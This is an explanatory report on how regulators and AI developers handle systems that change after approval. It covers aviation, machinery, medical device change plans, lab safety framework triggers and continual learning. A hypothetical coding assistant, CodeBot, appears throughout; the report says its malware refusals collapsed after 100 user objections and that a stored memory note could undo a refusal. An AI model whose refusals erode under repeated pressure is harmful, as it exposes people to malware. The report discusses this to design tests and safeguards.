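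One reason to fix a system before approval is that aviation safety depends on a designer who answers for the design. The FAA's test for learned AI is whether the algorithm is under the designer's direct control. The FAA also insists that AI is a tool and cannot be accountable. If an aircraft system changed its own behaviour between flights, its designer would be responsible for a version they had never examined.

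The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has put the same limit into more detailed guidance. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning, in which the model continues to learn in operation. EASA also limits what frozen models may do. Aviation engineers grade each function by how bad the consequences of a failure would be. EASA will at first accept models trained on labelled examples only below the two most critical grades, and models trained on unlabelled data only at a low grade.

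These limits show that neither authority treats freezing as sufficient proof of safety. In conventional software, engineers can trace each part of the design back to a requirement for the aircraft. According to the FAA, they can't do this when thousands of learned weights replace the design, even if the weights never change again. Freezing gives engineers a fixed system to test, but they still need new test methods.

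None of this is yet a binding rule written for machine learning. The FAA's roadmap is a strategy that the agency intends to revise. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 and its first proposed detailed specifications on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the specifications, makes Issue 02 their basis. EASA still described the specifications as a proposal in September 2026.

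EASA then proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and closed the consultation on 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. In its announcement, EASA (2026) does not mention an extension to learning in operation. Reinforcement learning does not require such an extension, since a developer can train a model in a simulator and freeze it before the first flight.

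### Self-evolving machinery

By contrast, the EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, allows safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but an outside body must assess them before sale. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in advance, and the machine may not learn to exceed them if doing so could create a hazard. For example, a forklift truck could get better at recognising pedestrians in a particular warehouse, but it could not learn to brake later than the manufacturer allowed.

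How much this encourages manufacturers to freeze their systems depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the Regulation does not define. On a narrow reading, the term covers only components that keep learning after sale, so a manufacturer could avoid the compulsory outside assessment by freezing the model. Intertek (2025) favours a broader reading, under which a model that acquired its behaviour through training still counts as self-evolving after the manufacturer has fixed it, so freezing would not avoid the assessment. Intertek sells certification services and gains if more products need assessment, but the lack of a definition is still a real difficulty for manufacturers.

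For machinery, the EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, mainly changed which law sets the requirements for AI. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that machinery has moved to a different section of the Act's list of regulated products, so certain obligations under the Act no longer apply to it. The European Commission must set requirements for machinery through separate legal acts. Social Europe's article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the deadline as August 2028 and criticises the gap in protection until then.

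Published summaries disagree on this point. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists machinery among the products for which the Omnibus only postponed AI Act duties, to August 2028. The text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted on 16 June supports the other account, because its title names the Machinery Regulation as one of the three laws it amends. The special treatment of learning components appears to have survived, as IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* still describes self-evolving systems as central to the rules for machinery.

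The change came out of a dispute about duplicate regulation. The Parliament wanted to take all such products out of the Act, arguing that other laws already regulated them heavily (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*). The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. Until the Commission acts, a manufacturer of AI braking for forklifts must comply with the Machinery Regulation's general safety duties and its provisions on self-evolving behaviour, but not with the AI Act's detailed requirements on matters such as training data.

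### When AI laboratories test again

Developers of general-purpose models follow a voluntary version of the same practice with each release. Between releases, they need a rule for deciding when a model has changed so much that its last evaluation is out of date, and the three best-known safety frameworks use different rules.

Early AI safety policies used numerical thresholds to decide when to evaluate a model again. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in method, more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set the threshold at a fourfold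 increase in the areas relevant to risk, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

OpenAI's second framework, from April 2025, relied less on numbers. It covered new frontier models before release. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, such as a major new feature, if the change meant that the earlier report no longer reasonably applied. The companies revise these frameworks often, so the triggers described here may differ in other editions. Developers can't revise a regulator's rules in this way.

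| Framework | Increase in effective compute | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | A major advance in algorithms |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed figure | A new frontier model, or a significant change in deployment |

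Triggers based on compute suit a developer who trains models in large, separate runs, but they would work badly for CodeBot after September. If each day's updates used 0.1% as much compute as the original training, total compute would take 3,000 days, or more than eight years, to reach four times the original amount. A six-month limit would come sooner, but in the example above CodeBot's refusals collapsed after 100 objections, which a popular product might receive in an hour.

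The numerical triggers are also meant to detect new capabilities, so they could miss a model that becomes more willing to help attackers without becoming more capable. OpenAI's clause on changed deployment could cover this case, because switching on weight learning is clearly a major new feature, and switching on memory may be one too. But OpenAI itself decides whether the earlier report still applies.

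### Fixed weights and growing memory

A model with fixed weights and a growing memory is hard to fit into this view. When CodeBot saved a note about the new storage library, its answers changed but its weights did not. If the notes count as part of the input, CodeBot still meets the second half of the FDA's definition of a locked algorithm, because the algorithm has not changed. If they count as part of the system, CodeBot stopped being locked in April. The definition does not settle which reading is right, because the FDA wrote it for programs such as classifiers, which take in a scan and return a label.

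Barez treats memory as the lesser problem because a developer can delete a harmful document. But deletion only repairs a system after somebody has noticed a fault. It does not make earlier test results apply to a system whose memory the testers never saw. The testers also could not test every possible memory, because 20 stored facts, each either true or false, already allow more than a million combinations.

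If CodeBot's memory is reset before every session, it always starts in the same state as when the evaluators began testing it, although the conversation can still move it away from that state. The drawback is that the programmer must explain again every morning that her project uses the new library.

A developer can instead limit the kinds of information the memory may hold. Limiting its length would achieve little, because one short note that a user does authorised security work could undo a refusal. CodeBot might store a programmer's preferred style, programming language and library versions, but nothing about what she is allowed to request. Testers could then fill the memory with the most troublesome values the rules permit and repeat the malware requests.

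In aviation, EASA similarly requires applicants to define the conditions in which a model may operate, choose training data that match them and monitor the data in operation. A developer could also treat stored notes as inputs with a declared range. This is feasible for a list of library versions but much harder for notes in ordinary prose, where a harmless-looking sentence can have an unpredicted effect. For such notes, a reset is the only one of these measures that restores the state the evaluators tested.

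### Faults that wait for a repair

Fixing a system before approval also preserves its mistakes. Social Europe describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. Every truck with the same version may have the same fault, and will keep it until the manufacturer has trained, tested and distributed a repair. The FAA acknowledges that data from service can reveal a fault quickly, but that having to show each update is safe limits how often a manufacturer can release one. A fixed system can also get worse when something it depends on changes, as CodeBot did when the storage library changed.

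Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly people would notice a bad repair. Suppose a fault causes two harmful errors a day and testing the repair takes 30 days, so waiting allows 60 errors. Suppose also that an untested repair has a one-in-ten chance of introducing a new fault that causes 20 errors a day. If users notice the new fault after 14 days, releasing the repair at once causes an expected 0.1 × 20 × 14 = 28 errors, so waiting is worse. If they take 60 days, the expected number is 120, and the manufacturer should test first.

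Defenders of fixed systems reply that testing can be made faster. If the manufacturer in this example could finish testing in five days, only ten errors would occur during the wait, and testing first would be better in both cases, provided the tests caught the new fault. The FAA wants methods of assurance that are "sufficient and proportional", so that a small revision need not repeat the original system's whole assurance process. US medical rules already let some changes through without a new application. The FDA asks for one when a software change could bring a new risk of significant harm, alters a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects how the device performs in the clinic.

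It is hard to know which repairs are small. A programmer who corrects one line of conventional software can often work out which functions it affects, but retraining a model to correct one answer can alter others that seem unrelated. In 2023, an update to GPT-4 broke customers' software by adding formatting marks to the code it generated. A fast route for repairs therefore needs a broad set of automatic tests that the developer can run on the whole system within hours, whatever the size of the change.

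In the meantime, the developer can restrict the system without retraining it. A forklift manufacturer can lower the trucks' top speed in aisles with poor visibility, and CodeBot's developer can block the function that produces broken uploads. These restrictions also change what users get, and they need testing, but an engineer can inspect a speed limit or a blocked function and predict most of its effects.

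## The case for approving planned changes in advance

Testing every update takes time, and releases take longer still when a regulator reviews each significant change after the manufacturer has made it. The regulator can instead review planned changes in advance. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can submit a plan with the device that lists certain later changes and explains how the manufacturer will test each one. If the FDA accepts this predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as they pass the tests. Hospitals still receive only tested versions, but the FDA no longer sees the results before each release.

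The FDA suggested such plans in its 2019 discussion paper on locked and adaptive algorithms, and Congress gave them a legal basis in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that, under this law, a change that follows the plan needs no supplementary application if the device remains safe and effective. The law covers all medical devices. The FDA gives advice specific to AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. The advice is not binding and plans are optional, but a manufacturer without one must still apply again for each significant change.

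### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists the manufacturer's planned changes that would otherwise need a new application. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, officials recommend a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. They name three suitable kinds: retraining a model on new data to improve its measured performance, letting it accept input from new sources, and adapting it to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan could not cover turning a lung disease detector into a heart disease detector.

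The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of the update. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a commentary on the final guidance, says the test data should come from several sites and be independent of the training data. The protocol should also specify what triggers retraining and what results an update must achieve. A table links every listed change to the methods that apply to it.

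The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and compares the device after that change alone to the unmodified device. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Two updates that are harmless on their own can cause problems together, for example if one makes a detector more sensitive to faint shadows and the other extends it to a scanner that produces many of them.

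The plan should also state whether someone at the company will put each update into service manually or the software will do so automatically. The FDA calls a device that updates itself continuously learning or adaptive, and its officials suggest that a plan for automatic updates set "guardrails" on how far the updates can go.

Updates can also be global (the same for every copy of the device) or local (different from site to site). A local update can fit a device to one hospital's equipment and patients. But a fault at one hospital is then weaker evidence about the copies elsewhere, and each site needs enough cases of its own to test its version properly.

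Users need to know that the device has changed. The FDA recommends that the labelling mention the plan, and that the manufacturer revise the labelling after each update to describe the change, the evidence for it and the device's current performance. A doctor who has learned where the old version fails can then go back to checking the device more widely.

The protocol should require the manufacturer to record the failure and withhold the update if the update fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem. As Baumhardt explains, the manufacturer may correct a resolvable failure, test again and release the update if it passes. It may also repeat a test that failed for reasons unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted test images.

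Retesting gives a harmful update more chances to pass by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, the chance that it passes at least once in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A careful protocol would therefore limit the number of attempts and require fresh test data for each.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan has to check whether the change needs a new application, which it usually does. Releasing such a change without one can lead to enforcement, including seizure of the device.

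### An X-ray classifier that meets a new scanner

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays. When the FDA authorised it, the software detected 90% of collapsed lungs (its sensitivity) and cleared 88% of X-rays without one (its specificity). These results apply to scanners from three manufacturers. Hospitals keep buying new scanners whose images differ in contrast and noise, so the company's plan lets it retrain the software for up to four more scanner models.

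Under the plan, the company makes these updates manually and applies them to every copy of the software. The plan does not allow the company to extend the software to children, other diseases or photographs of X-rays. The main risk identified in the impact assessment is catastrophic forgetting.

The company therefore tests each update on both old and new scanners, using X-rays from at least three hospitals that it has kept out of training. Two radiologists have agreed on the correct answer for each image. The company then calculates the share p of n images that the software gets right, and allows for luck in the choice of images by taking the bottom of the 95% confidence interval:

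p − 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

This figure must be at least 87% for X-rays with a collapsed lung and at least 85% for those without, each 3 points below the original result. The first retrained version gives the following results.

| Scanner and type of X-ray | Correct answers | Share correct | Bottom of interval | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, collapsed lung | 364 of 400 | 91.0% | 88.2% | 87% |
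| New, no collapsed lung | 890 of 1,000 | 89.0% | 87.1% | 85% |
| Old, collapsed lung | 504 of 600 | 84.0% | 81.1% | 87% |
| Old, no collapsed lung | 900 of 1,000 | 90.0% | 88.1% | 85% |

The update works on the new scanner but fails on the old ones. The company finds that it retrained the software almost entirely on new images, so it mixes old ones back in and tests again on 600 fresh X-rays from the old scanners. This time the software finds 540 collapsed lungs, or 90%, and the bottom of the interval is 87.6%. The company also has to repeat the other three tests, because the weights have changed again. If the software passes those too, the company can release the update without asking the FDA.

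The number of images matters as much as the threshold. If the company had tested only 100 collapsed lungs from the new scanner and again found 91% of them, the bottom of the interval would be 85.4% and the update would fail. A rare disease or a small group of patients may not provide enough cases for a convincing test.

Until an update passes, the software rejects images from the new scanner and leaves them to the radiologist. After release, the company tracks radiologists' findings and reviews each batch of 100 confirmed collapsed lungs from that scanner. If the software has missed 18 or more, the company restores the earlier version and stops accepting the new scanner's images. This rule gives a false alarm in about 1% of batches if sensitivity is still 90%, and a correct alarm in about 73% if it has dropped to 80%. A hospital with two such patients a week would need almost a year to collect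 one batch, so the company has to pool cases from many hospitals.

### Bio-creep

A device can go through many updates under one plan, so it matters which earlier version the company compares each one with. Suppose a rule allows each update to be up to 1 percentage point less sensitive than the version it replaces. Some allowance is necessary, because no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal. But ten approved updates could then take the sensitivity from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. If the company must instead compare every update with the original, sensitivity cannot fall below 89%, apart from errors in the tests.

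Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual loss of effectiveness that can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses simulations to study whether automatically approving software updates would lead to the same kind of decline.

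They measured each version's sensitivity and specificity. An update f′ is acceptable in place of a version f if

m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε for every measure k, and m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one

where m_k is the value of measure k and ε is the permitted loss, which they set at 5 points. An update can therefore lose a little on one measure if it gains on the other.

A series of such trades can make a device worse on every measure. In one simulation, each update was acceptable when the manufacturer proposed it, although it was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measures swapped places with each update, so after two updates both were 1.25 points lower than at the start.

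In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better, which is closer to what a well-meaning manufacturer might submit. Feng and colleagues tried six approval policies, and the table gives the average sensitivity at the end of each simulation. The figure for the policy that approves nothing is the sensitivity of the original version.

| Policy | Comparison required | Steadily worsening proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
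|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | None | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Reset | Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | All approved versions, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | Similar to BAC, with more room after clear improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

When the proposals steadily worsened, the device lost about 7 points if each was compared with the last approved version, but only about 1 point if each was compared with the original. When the quality of the proposals rose and fell, comparison with the original did badly. The device had improved well beyond the original, so a much worse version could still compare well with it, and the policy let the manufacturer give up much of the improvement.

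BAC ("bad approval count") deals with both problems by requiring an update to be acceptable against every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad updates approved by chance. The manufacturer has an error budget of 0.2 expected bad approvals in a window of 15 time steps. If it allows a 5% chance of error for each proposal, four proposals use up the budget, and it must wait for old tests to leave the window before running more. BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") enlarges the budget when an update proves clearly better than the previous benchmark.

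This caution delays good updates. In a simulation where the model kept improving as data accumulated, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95% or 96%. But averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 92.2% with blind approval and 82.5% with BAC, because patients would have waited longer for the better versions under BAC.

A more serious weakness appears when conditions change over time. Feng and colleagues also simulated cases in which updates that were worse on average looked better at certain times. BAC approved some of them, and average sensitivity over the run was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for the original left alone. They recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably constant before using their methods. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval rules for data that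 shift over time. Feng and colleagues also suggest that experts examine the device thoroughly every couple of years and leave only the updates in between to an automatic rule.

The FDA's impact assessment uses the unmodified device as its reference, which guards against a gradual decline below the original standard but does not by itself protect later improvements. If the X-ray software reached a sensitivity of 95%, an update that lowered it back to 90% could still pass the company's tests. The company could prevent this by adding a second threshold based on the best version released so far.

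*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose a form of lung scarring. Under its plan, the new version had to meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, but the developers compared its results for subgroups of patients with those of the previous version. If they keep doing this over many updates, the targets will prevent overall performance from falling below the original standard, but performance for a subgroup could still gradually decline.

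### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices in the United States have no such plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43, or 5.4%, had an authorised plan. They then checked what the public could learn about each plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, gives the results:

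| Element on the public record | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Of the devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% on messages in the software and 30% on direct correspondence, with some using more than one method. These figures cover only what hospitals and researchers can check in the public record. They are weak evidence of the plans' quality, because the confidential applications may contain elements missing from that record.

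The exact number of plans is uncertain. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 more for radiology devices in 2025 alone. That total of 50 is more than Dabek and colleagues found in all specialties over three years. Differences in what counts as one device may explain part of the gap. The FDA's database also did not match the device's own summary for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans. On any of these counts, a large majority of devices have no plan.

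Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity. They say the barriers remain unidentified, since companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans. Uptake may be rising, at least in radiology, where about two thirds of the plans in the preprint date from 2025. The FDA has also refused a request to exempt software that helps detect disease in medical images from its usual review, and pointed to change control plans as the better way to handle updates.

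The radiology preprint scored the public documents for completeness on a scale of 0 to 8, and the average was 5. The documents contained little about how companies monitor performance after release or how much drift leads them to retrain. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether most of these devices have anything like the X-ray company's alarm at 18 missed cases.

### Whether any plan allows automatic learning

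No published account describes an authorised plan that lets a device's weights change through use without a person approving each update. The FDA does not rule out such a plan. At the webinar, Nicholas Petrick of the FDA confirmed that the guidance applies to devices that learn continuously and urged manufacturers to discuss automatic updates with the agency before submitting an application.

Practice seems to lag behind what the guidance permits. When the final guidance appeared in December 2024, the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were locked. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on the supervision of adaptive medical AI, still describes marketed devices as "generally locked", with controlled validation even for changes covered by a plan. The Fibresolve update fits this description, because its developers retrained a locked model and tested the result before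 release. The public summaries give too little detail to rule out an exception.

Automatic learning would require software to carry out the whole protocol, which means collecting new cases, obtaining correct answers for them, retraining the model, testing it on fresh data and blocking the release if the model fails. Obtaining correct answers is often the slowest step. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for cancer, where the correct answer is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. A weekly update to such a test would go into use long before anyone could know whether it was right.

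### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and software for ranking job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must show in a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

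Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The Act explicitly mentions learning in use, whereas the American law refers only to planned changes to devices in general.

But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. The X-ray company could record the scanners, test data and thresholds that it submitted to the FDA. It is unclear whether a vaguer entry, such as "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy", would be enough. Manufacturers of medical devices face a further difficulty because the same update must also satisfy the EU's medical device rules, which have no direct equivalent of a substantial modification.

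Outside scrutiny also varies more than in the United States. An independent body already examines the documentation of medical devices that need certification. For most other high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it can decide, at least at first, whether its own list of planned changes is specific enough.

Article 15(4) adds a duty only for learning systems. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Suppose a recruitment system learns from the careers of people a company hires. If it ranks applicants from one college too low, the company will interview and hire few of them, and the system will receive little evidence that it was wrong. The provider could have managers interview some applicants without seeing the ranking, and use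 the interview results to check it.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 Omnibus moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until authorities and courts begin to apply the exemption, providers can only guess how much detail is enough.

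### Systems with no short list of changes

The X-ray company knows what it wants to change, because it updates its model mainly because of new scanners. CodeBot's developer cannot say in September what the model will have learned from its users by October, and a single update may change the code it writes in dozens of programming languages. If a plan permitted "whatever the system learns from its users", the regulator would not know what changes it was approving.

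The American system has little experience with this problem. Amir Khan of the FDA told manufacturers that the agency's guidance covers generative AI but gives no specific recommendations for it. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI. Some people want a different framework for such devices, for example one that treats them more like health care providers than equipment.

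Defenders of advance approval can reply that a plan need not list the changes if it limits the behaviour that may result. Under the policies that Feng and colleagues tested, for example, a manufacturer may propose any modification, including an entirely new model, and approval depends only on how well it performs. CodeBot's plan could similarly allow any update as long as the model still refuses requests for malware, keeps customers' data private and asks before it deletes files.

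This works for a medical classifier partly because two numbers, sensitivity and specificity, cover most of what doctors need from it. CodeBot would need many more. Suppose its developer sets 200 limits and tests each one separately, and a harmless update has a 1% chance of failing each test. The chance that a harmless update fails at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The developer could make each test more lenient, but harmful changes would then pass more easily. It could also use far more test requests, but that would make each update slower and more expensive.

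Limits also cover only the problems that somebody anticipated. In 2023, a GPT-4 update broke customers' software by adding formatting marks, which no rule about malware, privacy or deletion would cover. A developer could add a test for that fault afterwards, but later updates could still cause other faults that nobody expected.

Advance approval is easier when a general-purpose model has a narrow use. Suppose a hospital uses one only to draft discharge letters from patients' records. The developer can measure how often the drafts omit a medicine or invent a diagnosis, and a plan could allow a new model as long as both rates stay below agreed limits. If doctors start asking it to recommend treatments, those measurements no longer cover everything it does, and the developer would need a new approval even if the model had not changed.

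## The case for systems that keep learning in use

CodeBot's developer cannot list in advance what the model will learn from its users. Some researchers see this as a reason to let it learn, because a developer who cannot foresee what a system will need to know cannot teach the system those things before release.

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error guided by a numerical reward, should keep learning after deployment. Most such systems stop learning once they are deployed. Their developers wait until performance has dropped too far, then train again and release a replacement, an approach the paper calls "train-then-fix".

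The argument applies only when the environment is too complex for the system to find the best possible behaviour with its time and computing power, and when the system still receives a trustworthy reward after release. A program that has solved checkers does not meet the first condition, because more learning could not improve its results. A robot vacuum cleaner in a private home may not meet the second, because nobody there regularly measures how well it cleans. Behdin and colleagues think coding assistants meet both, because the developer can see which suggestions programmers accept.

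They take their definition from earlier theoretical work, in which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never stop learning. An agent has a set of policies, which are rules for choosing what to do next, and a learning rule that picks one of them based on everything that has happened so far. The agent has stopped learning once its learning rule picks the same policy whatever happens next. If no policy available to it is best in every situation it may meet, an agent that keeps choosing between policies can do better than one that has settled on a single policy. But the definition concerns only the best agents, and a poor learning rule could just as well move a product from a good policy to a worse one.

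### Four sources of change

Behdin and colleagues identify four reasons why the situation a system faces will not stay the same after release.

A deployed system's actions can change the conditions it works in. A recommendation service that keeps suggesting one kind of film may alter what its users like. When the ride-hailing company Lyft sends a driver across town to collect a passenger, that driver can't take the next request nearby.

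Other changes are not caused by the system. Seasons pass, machines wear out and laws change. CodeBot's broken uploads in March are an example, because the maintainers of the storage library would have removed the old function whether or not CodeBot existed.

People can also change their minds about what the system should do. A company may decide to put privacy ahead of speed, or a regulator may add a new safety requirement.

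A deployed system will meet situations that no limited period of training could have covered. Some of these are rare disasters, which the system may treat as impossible because it has never seen one.

Learning from use handles some of the four better than others. It suits gradual outside changes best, because the reward keeps showing which behaviour works. It helps much less when people change the goal, because somebody must first rewrite the reward. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, gives a medical example. In 2016 international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically when researchers judged them by the new one. A model that kept learning from records labelled in the old way would have kept predicting the wrong thing. Rare disasters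 are also difficult, because a system can learn from the first one only after it has happened.

### Whether a fixed system is safer

Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed policies are "not a viably safer alternative", although defenders of fixed systems say that engineers can test such policies thoroughly and record their faults before anyone relies on them. They say that a fixed policy will either get worse as its environment changes or need people to step in, and they regard both as risky. They add that safety rules also change, and that a learning system might adapt to new ones without training from scratch.

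Their main example of safe deployment is Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a matching system that updated its own estimates from the results of live rides. Lyft's researchers acknowledged that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before releasing the system worldwide, they ran switchback experiments, alternating between the old and new systems and comparing the results. Lyft reported millions of additional rides a year and more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. Behdin and colleagues recommend similar experiments, constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learning system behaves unexpectedly.

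The reply shows that a fixed system can become unsafe without changing, but not that a learning system is safer, which would require comparing the harm each causes. "Human intervention" also includes replacing the old system with a tested new one, which is what most defenders of fixed systems propose.

The two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to keep learning, but they object that people usually decide when to retrain and what to change. They want the system to work this out from its own experience. They see the greatest need in fields that people understand poorly, such as exploring other planets, or where performance has no upper limit, such as trading shares. The argument is weaker for CodeBot, whose developer already knows that it must refuse requests for malware.

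Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) had earlier criticised the medical rules on different grounds in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*. Responding to the FDA's proposal of that year, they argued that its distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the main risks of medical AI. These include instability in the models themselves and distribution shift, which can make a locked algorithm worse.

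This weakens the case for relying on locking, but it doesn't justify unlocking systems. Babic and colleagues proposed continuously monitoring how medical AI performs as its surroundings change. According to Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, they also warned that subtle updates to a model's parameters can cause "large and costly mistakes". A hospital that followed their advice would have to monitor its systems closely whether or not they were learning.

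### How much accuracy unchanged systems lose

Two recent studies from Western Australia measured how unchanged models declined over several years. In both, a model estimates each emergency patient's chance of admission to hospital, using only what the triage nurse records on arrival. The hospital can add up these chances to forecast how many beds it will need. For example, three patients with chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give a forecast of 1.5 beds.

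Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used records of 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital between July 2018 and June 2024 to compare nine retraining schedules with a model that never changed. They replayed the last five years of records in order, as if the model had been in service. The unchanged model's forecasts were wrong by an average of 2.73 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day, so by the end the average error was more than a quarter of daily admissions. The average error of a model retrained every week fell from 2.47 beds to 1.78 over the same period.

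| Retraining schedule | Average error over five years, in beds a day |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
| Fortnightly | 2.61 |
| Monthly | 2.73 |
| Every 2 months | 2.88 |
| Every 3 months | 3.69 |
| Every 6 months | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 4.08 |
| Every 2 years | 3.94 |
| Every 3 years | 5.86 |
| Never | 7.69 |

The decline was much less visible in the AUROC, the measure that most such studies report. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who was admitted than to one who went home. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The unchanged model's AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799, while its bed error almost quadrupled.

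The two measures can diverge because the AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. Suppose a model gives 200 patients an average 20% chance of admission, and so forecasts 40 admissions. If the hospital starts admitting 25% of similar patients, there will be 50 admissions and the forecast will be 10 beds short. The model may still rank the patients exactly as well as before, in which case a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would see no problem.

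The same team found a similar pattern at a general hospital in Perth that treats adults and children. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), they trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the next six years. Without retraining, the model's average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than in training, but its forecasts were off by an average of 7.42 beds a day. Quarterly retraining reduced the error to 4.48 beds and half-yearly retraining reduced it to 4.02 (the abstract swaps these two figures), but the difference between the schedules was not significant.

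Retraining did not completely stop the decline at this hospital, as the retrained models' bed errors also rose over the six years. Williams and colleagues suggest this happened because each retraining used all the earlier records, so a large recent change still made up only a small part of the data. The worst quarter came in early 2022, during the state's first major wave of COVID-19. Another hospital in a calmer period might see a slower decline.

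Both studies replayed old records, but models in live use drift too. *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare*, a 2023 editorial, describes two models in the records system of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. One predicted which patients would return to hospital, and the other suicidal behaviour. Researchers compared the number of events with the number each model predicted and found that the two had drifted in different patterns, so a single maintenance schedule might not suit both.

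*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) tested models that predict the quality of a material used to make computer chips. Without regular retraining, their accuracy deteriorated quickly in practically every scenario. Retraining on a simple fixed schedule prevented this if the schedule kept up with changes in the data, and more frequent retraining generally improved results. The article recommends retraining periodically, for example after every five batches of material.

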